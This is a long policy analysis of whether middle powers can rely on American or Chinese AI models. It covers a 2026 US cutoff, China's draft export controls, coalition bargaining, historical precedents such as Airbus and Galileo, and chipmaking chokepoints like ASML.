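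China's government published a draft on 16 October that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The AI technologies include core technology for large language models, the design of AI chips, and AI that finds software vulnerabilities or writes malicious code. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the list was not aimed at any country.

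The exemptions matter more to middle powers than the number of technologies covered. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, and small models that run on a phone or similar device would also be exempt. But Beijing could restrict a Chinese company from installing a large model on a foreign customer's servers. A company that ran the same model from its own data centre abroad would face looser rules.

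If Kenya's health ministry used a Chinese model over the internet, the draft would not affect this access, and Beijing could still order the developer to cut it off. If the ministry asked the developer to install the model on Kenyan servers, where nobody in China could switch it off, the developer might need a licence. The draft therefore does not restrict the kind of access that gives governments outside China the least control.

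Open-weight models are a partial exception. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration has not stopped open releases so far, but it makes it easier for officials to block one.

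Beijing also has good reasons not to limit foreign access to its AI models. Chinese developers earn little from text models at home, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Limits on open models would undercut China's promise to help poorer countries develop, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*.

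None of these steps took a model away from foreign users, so China's record on AI models is better than America's so far. But China has cut off access to other technology. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China for several weeks, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of parts. Unlike the American order of June 2026, this was a direct response to a middle power's action.

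### Can allies rely on American access?

One reading of the record is that no ally can rely on American access. Washington cut off every foreigner's access to the best publicly available model without notice, over a problem that Anthropic considered minor. It published neither the order nor the rules that came later, and it kept the option of doing so again. A government that runs its tax office on American AI has to assume that a dispute it knows nothing about could interrupt the service.

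The other reading is that the system worked clumsily but quickly. The government had a security concern about two new models, their developer dealt with it, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. Nobody was trying to hurt Britain or Japan. Washington also has strong reasons to keep selling. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that long restrictions would help Chinese companies win customers abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, and no similar order has become public.

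Whether 19 days is "brief" depends on how the model is used. Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. Nineteen days is about 50 times that. A law firm could have gone back to Opus 4.8 and lost very little, but an emergency call centre that depended on one model and had no replacement ready could not have gone without it for even a day.

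The order was not aimed at allies, so an ally could not have prevented the cutoff by behaving well. For the same reason, the June case is weak evidence about whether the United States would cut off an ally to punish it. The Tech Prosperity Deal is better evidence. In that case, Washington held back cooperation that had barely started but left Britain's existing access alone.

The quick reversal may have depended on the order's unintended effect on Americans. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it had to turn Fable 5 off for its American customers too, and they had good reason to want it back. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could leave Americans' access intact. The pressure to lift it would then come mostly from foreigners, who do not vote in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to identify which users are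 foreign nationals to prepare for further controls.

On this evidence, access to American AI has been reliable enough for ordinary work, provided that users can fall back on an older model or another company's. Access to the newest models with strong cyber abilities has been much less reliable, and American organisations have been given priority. Better contract terms can help with ordinary work, but they will not make the Commerce Department share a model it considers dangerous.

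### Events that would change this assessment

A second suspension that applied only to foreigners would strongly support the more pessimistic reading. The evidence would be even stronger if the US government withdrew an older model that foreign hospitals and ministries already depended on, or threatened to do so during a dispute over taxes or trade. A pattern of releasing models to American companies months before allied ones would have much the same effect, even without a formal order.

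The case for optimism would be stronger if the administration published its testing framework and gave allied companies access on the same dates as American ones. The government's response to another serious flaw in a new model's safeguards would be a better test. If it let the developer fix the flaw while allied customers kept their access, its actions in June 2026 would look like a mistake that officials had learned from. An act of Congress with published criteria and a right of appeal would make access more predictable, but it might also make restrictions more common.

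For China, how companies release their next flagship models will be better evidence of future access than the wording of the final export list. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing the parameters of their best models within weeks of finishing them, the registration rule is mostly a formality. If they start offering their best models only through their own services, countries that planned to avoid dependence by downloading them will be left with the last versions they saved.

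## Whether a coalition could withstand pressure, and what its leverage is worth

A coalition could protect middle powers against another cutoff like the one in June 2026, but only if its members stayed in it. Washington might well want to stop a joint frontier model, which would compete with American companies and weaken American control. It could do so without confronting the whole coalition, by offering one member a better deal and waiting for the others to lose confidence.

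### The price of a member

Suppose a joint project would be worth 100 to each member if it succeeded, and membership costs each member 20. If every member stays, the project has a 50% chance of success, so staying is worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20). If one member leaves, the chance falls to 30% and staying is worth only 10 to each of the others.

An outside offer above 30 would therefore persuade the first member to leave, and one above 10 would persuade the second. If the second exit cut the chance of success to 10%, staying would have a negative value and the remaining members would leave without an offer, so Washington could end the project with two offers totaling a little over 40.

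It would have to pay more if members had already spent the 20 and could not get it back, because they would then compare the offer with the whole expected value of success.

| Members who have left | Chance of success | Exit price if the 20 is still to be paid | Exit price if the 20 is already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30 | 50 |
| One | 30% | 10 | 30 |
| Two | 10% | Nothing | 10 |

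This is why Leicht wants members of his moonshot to commit most of their resources irrevocably. But a country that has not yet signed has spent nothing, so its price is still 30, and Washington would do best to make its offers before the signing. Paying in instalments would also weaken the commitment. Leicht's $500 billion would be spent over four years, and parliaments usually vote on budgets annually. A member that had paid a quarter of its 20 would have an exit price of 35, not 50.

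Threats work like offers. If a member would lose 25 to a tariff by staying and gain a new data centre worth 10 by leaving, the effect is the same as an offer of 35.

An offer is also worth less if the recipient doubts that it will last. Winter-Levy and two co-authors point out that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before Washington ordered the company to cut off all foreigners. If a member thought that an offer of 40 had only an even chance of being honoured, it should value the offer at about 20 and stay in the coalition. Washington's unpredictability is probably the strongest reason for countries to join a coalition. Leicht says that more might do so after "another Fable episode or two".

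### How Washington could retaliate

Blocking chip exports would be the most direct form of pressure. Leicht thinks it would be very easy, because the legal powers exist, one American company, Nvidia, dominates the supply, and other American buyers would gladly take the chips. His main hope is that Nvidia would oppose a block, since it wants as many customers as possible and has far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does.

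Brookings expects Washington to react even to its more modest coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, or require American cloud companies to police what their foreign customers do. It could also put tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds.

Pressure that exploits military dependence may be harder to resist than any of these. A country that flies American fighter jets needs American spare parts and software for decades. In July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told allies that access to the American defence industry is "a privilege, not a right". The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism* discusses his remark alongside Europe's efforts to depend less on the United States.

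Washington may also make countries choose between groups. According to Brookings, Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. The draft says they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is China's WAICO, but the draft doesn't name China, so American officials could apply the same words to a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

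The letter matters because Brookings would let coalition members sign their own deals with American companies. A member could then accept an American data centre without leaving the coalition, so offering one would be a poor way to lure it out. If the coalition required exclusivity, the same offer would give the member a reason to leave.

### Airbus, Galileo and Gaia-X

Governments have tried to build shared alternatives to American technology before, with very different results.

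Airbus lost one of its founding governments early. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to build a wide-body airliner with Rolls-Royce engines. Rolls-Royce then won the contract to power a rival American airliner, Lockheed's TriStar. The British government withdrew in 1969, but France and West Germany continued. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed as a contractor and made the wings, and Britain's state-owned aerospace company bought a 20% share in 1979.

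The first Airbus entered service in 1974 and sold badly for several years. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. The US trade representative's office put European governments' subsidised financing at $18 billion over about four decades. In 2019, after the World Trade Organization ruled against the subsidies, the United States retaliated with tariffs on $7.5 billion worth of European goods a year, including aircraft, wine, cheese and whisky. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021.

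Brookings credits Airbus's success to a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery, and binding orders from airlines. An AI coalition could copy all of that, but it would have less time to recover from losing a member. A good aircraft design sells for decades, while Leicht expects a frontier model to stay at the frontier for about three months, so a coalition that took as long as Airbus did to recover would fall too far behind to catch up. Airbus's experience with American suppliers is more encouraging. It used General Electric engines on its first airliner, and General Electric was happy to have the customer, much as Leicht hopes Nvidia would be.

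Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, faced American objections from the start. Europeans wanted a system that, unlike GPS, the US military could not switch off. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to warn them about the plan, and the following March the State Department said in a paper that there was "no compelling need" for Galileo. EU transport ministers released €450 million for its development later that month.

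The strongest American objection was technical. One of Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming its own signal. Under American pressure, the EU agreed in June 2004 to change its signal but went ahead with the project, and the United States accepted the system.

Galileo's worst delays came from Europe itself. A plan for private companies to pay much of the cost collapsed in 2007. The EU took over the funding, budgeting €3.4 billion for 2007–2013 and about €7 billion for 2014–2020, which also covered a smaller companion system. Services began in December 2016, eight years after the original target.

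Contributions that members cannot recover may not keep them in a joint project, as Britain's exit from Galileo shows. When Britain left the EU, it lost its role in the secure part of the satellite system and the roughly £1.2 billion it had already put in. It then considered building its own system for £3–5 billion, but gave up in 2020. The money already invested did not keep Britain in because voters were not thinking about Galileo when they chose to leave the EU. An AI project could also lose a member through an election decided on other issues.

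Galileo was also an easier project than a coalition's frontier model would be. European companies could build most of the satellites, whereas the model would need millions of American chips. And the United States could accept a second navigation system fairly easily, because its own still worked just as well.

Gaia-X failed without any American campaign against it. Germany and France announced it in 2019 as a way for European cloud services to work together under European rules. It became an association in Brussels, and Germany put more than €100 million into pilot projects. American and Chinese cloud companies joined, and Scaleway, a French founding member, left in 2021 in protest at their influence. Brookings describes Gaia-X as having little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

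Gaia-X's founders mostly meant to write common standards, so it is a little unfair to blame the project for not producing a rival to Amazon. But many recent announcements about AI cooperation look more like Gaia-X than Airbus. The Canadian–German alliance, for example, has named contacts and possible topics but no product or shared budget, and the United States would have little need to break up a coalition like that.

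### Whether middle powers have enough in common

These precedents were all European, and most of the countries involved shared a parliament and a court. A coalition that included Canada, Japan or India would have less to hold it together.

Colby made this argument in posts on X on 14 July 2026, a week after a NATO summit in Turkey. He wrote that middle powers lack "a coherent basis for alignment", according to Hioe (2026), and that he was less worried about them replacing the United States than about a few allies wasting time and money trying. NDTV's *Why A Post By A Senior US Defence Official About 'Allies'* identifies Canada as the immediate target, since Carney has based his foreign policy on cooperation among middle powers. Colby was mainly discussing defence, where he said nobody could match the quality and scale of American equipment. His argument may fit AI better than defence, because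 European countries at least make their own tanks and fighter jets.

Dye (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, drawing on the history of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of mostly former colonies that refused to join either side in the Cold War. Its members had very different governments but shared a hatred of colonialism. Today's middle powers include former colonies and former colonisers. They disagree about Russia, and many in the Global South distrust binding treaties, which European countries regard as a source of strength. Dye expects them to work together on trade and perhaps on technologies such as pharmaceuticals. He doubts that an alliance to develop advanced military technology would extend beyond Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

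The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, collected five replies to Colby in *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Özgür Ünlühisarcıklı largely agrees with him that there is no middle-power movement, but thinks countries can cooperate on particular goals without one. He also argues, as Walt did, that states balance against threats and not just power, so Washington should ask why its allies have begun to feel threatened. Chris Ogunmodede likewise expects African countries to form coalitions on single issues, because their rivalries and foreign ties differ too much for a bloc.

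Carrie Lee puts more of the blame on Washington, which she thinks has bullied its allies into looking for alternatives. If this continues, she expects other suppliers to eventually replace American ones. Martin Quencez observes that the idea appeals to both supporters and opponents of a stronger EU, and that telling voters there is no alternative to the United States will not persuade them. Sharinee Jagtiani says that countries with a vital niche in technology, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, are useful partners for Washington, and that many have already joined Pax Silica.

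Colby wrote that countries can no longer take American engagement for granted. An Australian reply in The Strategist, *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it*, argues that this is a very good reason to have another plan. The article also says that middle powers are all democracies at similar levels of development. That is true of the countries Leicht would invite, but not of a coalition that includes India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

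Colby is probably right that middle powers will not form a worldwide bloc, but a shared AI project needs only perhaps three to six governments that want the same thing for several years. The harder problem is that even close allies fear different countries. Canada has recently had more trouble with Washington than with Beijing, while Japan relies on American forces to deter China. In the example above, it would take very different offers to get each of them to leave.

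### Britain as organiser or first to leave

Britain is the most awkward case. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and an earlier Chatham House paper, *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), recommends using that year to build "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects.

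But Leicht also thinks Britain is the ally most likely to qualify for a generous American offer, such as large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that a coalition could count on Britain to refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some American models before their release, which most coalition members would not be able to do. Britain would put that access at risk if it led a rival project.

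Britain could much more easily lead on safety. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, and says this requires the support of both the United States and China. That goal is sensible, but needing Washington's cooperation gives Britain another reason to avoid a dispute over chips.

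### The chokepoints middle powers hold

Middle powers could also try to deter American pressure. Their companies control several chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make and buyers cannot quickly replace. The market shares below for memory and materials are rough industry estimates, and the replacement times are even rougher.

| Input | Share of supply | Time to replace | Exposure to US rules |
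|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands: 100% | Probably many years | Very high, since key parts come from California |
| Mirrors for these machines | Zeiss, in Germany: 100% | Probably as long as the machines | High, because they are useful only inside ASML's machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea: about 80%; Micron, in the United States: most of the rest | Three to four years for a new factory | High, since a 2024 US rule covers it |
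| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips | Japanese companies: about 90% | One to several years, depending on the type | Probably the lowest of the four |

ASML's position is the strongest. An EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, heating them to about 220,000°C, and guides the resulting light through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of extremely thin layers. Developing it took decades and probably tens of billions of dollars, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints* by Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* reports that China had built a prototype by December 2025, but that it was not yet commercially viable. Older deep ultraviolet machines offer a partial way round. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) projects that the several hundred China has will be capable of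 printing millions of high-end chips in 2026.

Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made anywhere with American technology, software or equipment. The version issued in December 2024 covers chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Such a rule can forbid ASML to sell a machine to China but cannot force it to sell one to an American company, so the Dutch government can still withhold machines.

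A coalition that stopped supplying American companies could not legally replace them with Chinese customers. Washington could also stop American parts from reaching ASML, which makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and gets their light source from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. Without the licence or the light source, ASML would soon have no EUV machines for the Netherlands to withhold.

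The inputs also differ in how quickly their loss would hurt. A factory can keep printing chips with the EUV machines it already has, so a ban on sales would mostly slow expansion. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would do damage much sooner. Every AI chip needs its own memory, and photoresist keeps for only months, so shortages of either would stop production faster. But South Korea and Japan control those supplies, and Leicht doubts that either country would reliably join.

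The damage would also spread beyond America. ASML sells almost entirely to Asia and the United States, and its largest customer is TSMC in Taiwan, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, including the ones a joint project would be trying to buy. To put pressure on Washington, the coalition would have to harm Taiwan and the coalition's own supply of chips.

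### When countries have used chokepoints

Japan tried something like this in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running. Their owners found other suppliers, South Korea paid for domestic production, and Japanese sales of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, fell sharply. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, having gained little from them and given its customers a reason to depend on it less.

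Ward-Jackson, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares a chokepoint to a bee's sting, because a country loses it after using it once. He adds that a government cannot simply order a private company to give up its best customers, and that ASML's technical lead depends partly on working closely with them.

The Dutch experience is the best evidence about pressure from Washington. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China deep ultraviolet machines, the older type. Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both countries about the negotiations:

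- In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, partly to show the Dutch that it would bear costs too.
- In January 2023 the two governments reached an unpublished deal, and the Netherlands announced its controls that June.
- In October 2023 Washington extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch machines.
- In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted matching controls.

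In return for Dutch cooperation, ASML could keep shipping machines to China during an agreed transition, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. But the Netherlands adopted controls it would not have imposed so soon on its own, and when ASML's shipments rose more than the United States wanted, the Dutch government revoked some licences.

Several American officials said they should have pushed harder. They had held back from using the foreign direct product rule against the Netherlands mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of those interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

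This undermines the view that having ASML gives the Netherlands power over the United States. It is weaker evidence about a coalition, because the Dutch were alone and never threatened to withhold anything. Former officials may also remember themselves as bolder than they were. Innovation Origins reported that in late 2023 Laurens Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament, proposed asking the EU to respond to the American restrictions with its new Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows retaliatory tariffs. The Dutch government chose to match the American rules.

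American lawmakers have since become less patient. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to show progress in matching American controls on chipmaking equipment. According to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department would then apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, although a waiver could allow more time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

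Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions. The great power must have no easy substitute, a cutoff must hurt the great power more than the middle power, and the middle power must be able to survive retaliation for a while. ASML meets the first condition but not the other two. A coalition might do better on the third, since 30 countries can share the cost of a tariff, but it would still depend on American chips, cloud services and weapons.

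### Threatening to withhold

Leicht would use the chokepoints anyway. Under his "coercion shield", the coalition would threaten to withhold EUV machines and raw materials if Washington blocked chip sales to the moonshot. If East Asian countries joined, it would threaten to withhold memory chips too. He agrees that chokepoints are of limited use in normal times, but gives two reasons why this threat might work.

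The coalition would be asking for very little. Washington would only have to let an American company keep selling its products to a project that most American officials would expect to fail. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, whose business depends on a steady supply of chips from TSMC, and which could lobby the administration from inside the country. Aiming at Nvidia makes sense if, as Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, private companies now hold much of the power that middle-power strategies attribute to states. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value is only just below Germany's annual output.

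Brookings advises against such threats. It wants the coalition to make mutual dependence more visible and better organised, but not to use it to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers hope to avoid. American officials can work out for themselves how losing Dutch machines and Korean memory would affect their AI industry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* takes a middle position and recommends holding such leverage jointly with allies as a deterrent, but not using it routinely.

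The disagreement arises partly because the two plans have different needs. Brookings' coalition would keep working with American suppliers and could survive some friction. Leicht's project would fail if the chips stopped coming, so it needs a deterrent even if that risks a quarrel. The Dutch interviews support Leicht on one point. If American officials never worried about retaliation that nobody had mentioned, visible dependence alone may not restrain them.

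But a threat that the coalition would not carry out is worse than no threat. Before threatening to stop exports, its members would have to agree on who would stop which ones and how to compensate the companies and countries that lost most. Otherwise, the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a threat made for everyone's benefit, and it would be the obvious member for Washington to buy off.

### Why the same leverage cannot buy two things

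Leicht admits that the coercion shield would use the coalition's strongest leverage to protect the project, so the coalition could not also use that leverage to secure access to American models. To see why, suppose, in another invented example, that losing the coalition's machines and materials would do the United States 100 units of harm. Letting the joint project buy American chips would do 60 units, because the project might succeed, and guaranteeing the coalition access to the newest American models would do 70. The United States should accept either demand alone to avoid the loss of 100, but it should refuse both together, because they would do 130 units of harm.

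Making the demands one after the other does not help. If Washington sold the chips but refused the models, the coalition could withhold its machines, but then it would have nothing left to stop Washington from blocking the chips too. If the coalition accepted the refusal instead, American officials would have less reason to believe its next threat.

Holding several chokepoints adds less leverage than it seems to. Once a memory shortage has stopped AI chips from shipping, withholding photoresist does little further damage. A second chokepoint is mainly useful as a backup if a member leaves or if American companies find a substitute for the first, which becomes more likely over time.

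A smaller project would leave the coalition more to bargain with. If it wanted only enough chips for a backup model, Washington might lose 10 by selling them, instead of 60. Granting access to the newest models as well would bring the total loss to 80, and the United States would still do better to agree.

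## The risk of being shut out of both ecosystems

If a coalition spends its money and leverage on a joint model and still falls behind, the two great powers may no longer want it as a partner. Its members would then have no good AI of their own and no reliable supplier. This risk is probably the best argument for siding with a great power early.

### How a country could end up with neither

Leicht has made most parts of this argument, though in different places. Together they give this sequence:

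1. Several middle powers put their money, engineers and spare electricity into a joint model. They also use up goodwill in Washington, perhaps by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment.
2. The model falls behind, because American labs keep improving theirs while the coalition is still building data centres.
3. Meanwhile, the United States and China form closed blocs, and each shares its best AI only with countries in its own bloc.
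4. The coalition's members give up and ask to join one of the blocs.
5. The bloc's leader admits only countries that supply something it needs and that it trusts with its technology. The latecomers now have less to offer, and they have made themselves harder to trust.
6. They have to make do with their outdated model and whatever older AI they can still buy or download.

Leicht told Reed that middle powers could become "sufficiently useless allies" if they concentrated on their own models or closed their markets to American ones. They would have neglected what the United States lacks, such as the factories and laboratories that turn an AI's discoveries into medicines or robots. Washington also has an incentive to rebuild American industry so it needs its allies less. A new memory-chip factory takes three to four years to build, so an American company could open one while middle powers spent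 four years on a moonshot that failed. South Korea's memory chips would then give the country less leverage in negotiations.

China might turn latecomers away for different reasons. It has few chips to spare, and a country that relies on American weapons could hardly join a Chinese bloc without putting those weapons at risk.

If a country ties its ministries to one ecosystem and the other then produces much better AI, the country still has a supplier, and portable software would help it switch. A country whose patron drops it after several years has at least trained its staff and used good AI in the meantime. It can protect itself with a fallback model and by supplying something its patron would miss. Neither precaution does much for a country outside both blocs, because it has nobody to switch to and no patron to bargain with. Its best protection is to stay useful and trustworthy while it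 builds.

Britain's nuclear programme suggests that a country that builds alone does not always lose its patron. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, an American partner in the wartime bomb project. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs with it again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had made Washington keener on scientific allies, but Britain's progress also made it a more useful partner. An AI coalition that came close to the frontier might get a similar welcome, but one that failed badly would not.

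### When a country can stay neutral

In a July 2025 AI Frontiers article, Leicht described three ways the great powers might treat AI, and each leaves a different amount of room for neutrality.

If both great powers guard AI as they would a weapon, they share their best models only with countries they trust, and a neutral country gets older ones. To gain access, a country has to be so important to one power's supply chain or alliances that excluding it would seriously harm that power. It also has to prove that it can keep secrets, by running secure data centres, enforcing export controls and protecting models from theft.

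Neutrality works well if both powers sell AI the way exporters sell oil. A country then needs only enough income to buy it, which could come from minerals, data or manufacturing. It can seek good terms from both sides, as India has tried to do in recent years. It also loses little by joining one side late, since oil exporters don't usually turn away customers for having once drilled their own wells.

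Leicht thinks countries face the hardest choice if the United States guards its AI to protect its lead while China, unable to catch up, spreads cheap or free models to win customers and allies. A neutral country could then manage on Chinese models for years. But if American AI suddenly became important to its security or its companies, it would have already turned down the United States as the patron it needed.

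A country could be shut out completely only in the first of these worlds, where both powers guard their AI. As long as China keeps selling, a country that Washington refuses can still get AI that is some months behind the best. The risk therefore depends as much on Beijing's decisions as on Washington's.

Leicht expected governments to guard AI more closely if it proved more useful to armies than to businesses, if the best models stayed well ahead of the freely available ones, and if chips remained scarce. Chips are still scarce, and the best models' lead is still roughly the half-year he estimated. Military usefulness has changed the most, since models can now break into well-protected networks without help. So far Washington has let most American models be sold freely and held back only some of the newest, for weeks or months. China also still lets its models be sold freely, although its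 draft export controls would give it more power to stop sales.

Leicht described another policy, between selling and guarding, in which a power uses exports to win allegiance and requires its customers to stop dealing with the other side. He saw the Biden administration's chip tiers as an example. Washington's recent diplomacy looks more like this than like either extreme.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

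The State Department has drafted a letter warning countries that it would exclude them from the American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's WAICO, according to an August 2026 Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It would also send the warning to countries that had signed only the June statement on AI opportunity and had never joined Pax Silica.

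Kazakhstan appears to have prompted the letter. In June it became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, and it then joined WAICO. In August it was the only country known to belong to both. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, explains why this is awkward for Washington. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require, and China has already used its near-monopolies on such minerals as a weapon in the tariff war. Expelling Kazakhstan would discourage others from joining both groups, but it might also push a valuable supplier towards China.

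A country can apparently belong to both groups as long as both want something from it. But membership in either does not guarantee good AI, since neither group entitles its members to chips or models. For the same reason, a country expelled from Pax Silica today would lose little beyond some shared investment opportunities. Expulsion would become a serious threat if Washington made chip licences or early access to models depend on membership.

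It is not clear whether the department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment. Brookings had no firmer information on 8 September.

China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such steps would only "stifle global AI advances". ChinaTechNews reported in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) that WAICO added nine signatories in its first month. In a position paper released that July, the Chinese government argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. This principle suits China, which is behind the United States and gains whenever a country that might have joined the American side declines to choose.

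### A second Pax Silica declaration

The ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November agreed that protecting AI supply chains is a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Like most other Pax Silica members, Kazakhstan did not sign. 凤凰网 reported that the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days.

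The declaration does not mention China by name, and Bureaucracy Times notes that it leaves open how the signatories will carry out their promises. Neither outlet reports any rule against also belonging to WAICO. The working group on technology security is the most important thing to watch. If it drew up a common list of AI technologies that members may not share with outsiders, Pax Silica would start to become a closed bloc.

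China responded in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily. The article argues that exclusive supply chains raise costs for everyone and promises that China will stay open even as others put up barriers. But less than six weeks earlier, the Chinese government had published its own draft controls on AI exports.

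*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend in that year's international conferences on AI governance.

### Evidence against a clean split

So far, membership in these groups has not determined who gets AI. Canada is not in Pax Silica, which Bean lists among the usual criticisms of the group, yet Canadian companies buy American models and chips much as German companies do. Japan and South Korea helped found the group, but in June 2026 their citizens lost access to Anthropic's newest models along with everyone else.

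The great powers have also become friendlier. In September Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, though the leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

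Middle powers could be shut out of both ecosystems even if the world does not split into hostile blocs. If the United States and China reached an agreement on AI safety, it could limit who else may have the most capable models. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, and under it most of the world promised to do without nuclear weapons.

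Many middle powers are joining every group instead of choosing between them, according to a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Science and Technology Daily quotes this finding approvingly. But the report covers the debate over AI regulation, where joining another group mostly requires attending more meetings, while keeping two suppliers of chips and models is much more expensive.

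Some researchers reject the two-bloc picture. The Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge argues that AI production is too complex for one superpower to control, and that countries should reject the supposed choice between the two. A critique published by the Geneva Graduate Institute warns that offering poorer countries a choice of blocs makes choosing one look like their only option. These are fair objections to treating the split as inevitable. But only two of the many countries that help to produce AI make the best models, and a country that needs those models has to deal with at least one of the two.

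### A worked example of timing

The risk of building first depends on how likely the blocs are to close before a country has finished. Suppose, with invented values, that siding with the United States early is worth 80 to a country, or 20 if Washington later cuts it off. Joining a pooled frontier project is worth 90 if the project succeeds, which has a 20% chance. If it fails, the country asks a great power for access, which is worth 60 if the blocs are still open and 10 if they have closed.

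Pooling is worth 66 on average (20% of 90 plus 80% of 60) if the blocs are certain to stay open, but only 26 if they are certain to close. Siding early is worth 80 if there is no cutoff risk, and 0.6 less for each percentage point of that risk.

| Chance that the blocs close | Average value of pooling | Pooling beats siding early if the risk of a cutoff is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 23% |
| 50% | 46 | 57% |
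| 100% | 26 | 90% |

If the blocs have an even chance of closing, the country should therefore pool only if it thinks Washington is more likely than not to cut it off. Pooling would also carry a 40% chance of the worst outcome, in which the project fails and the blocs have closed.

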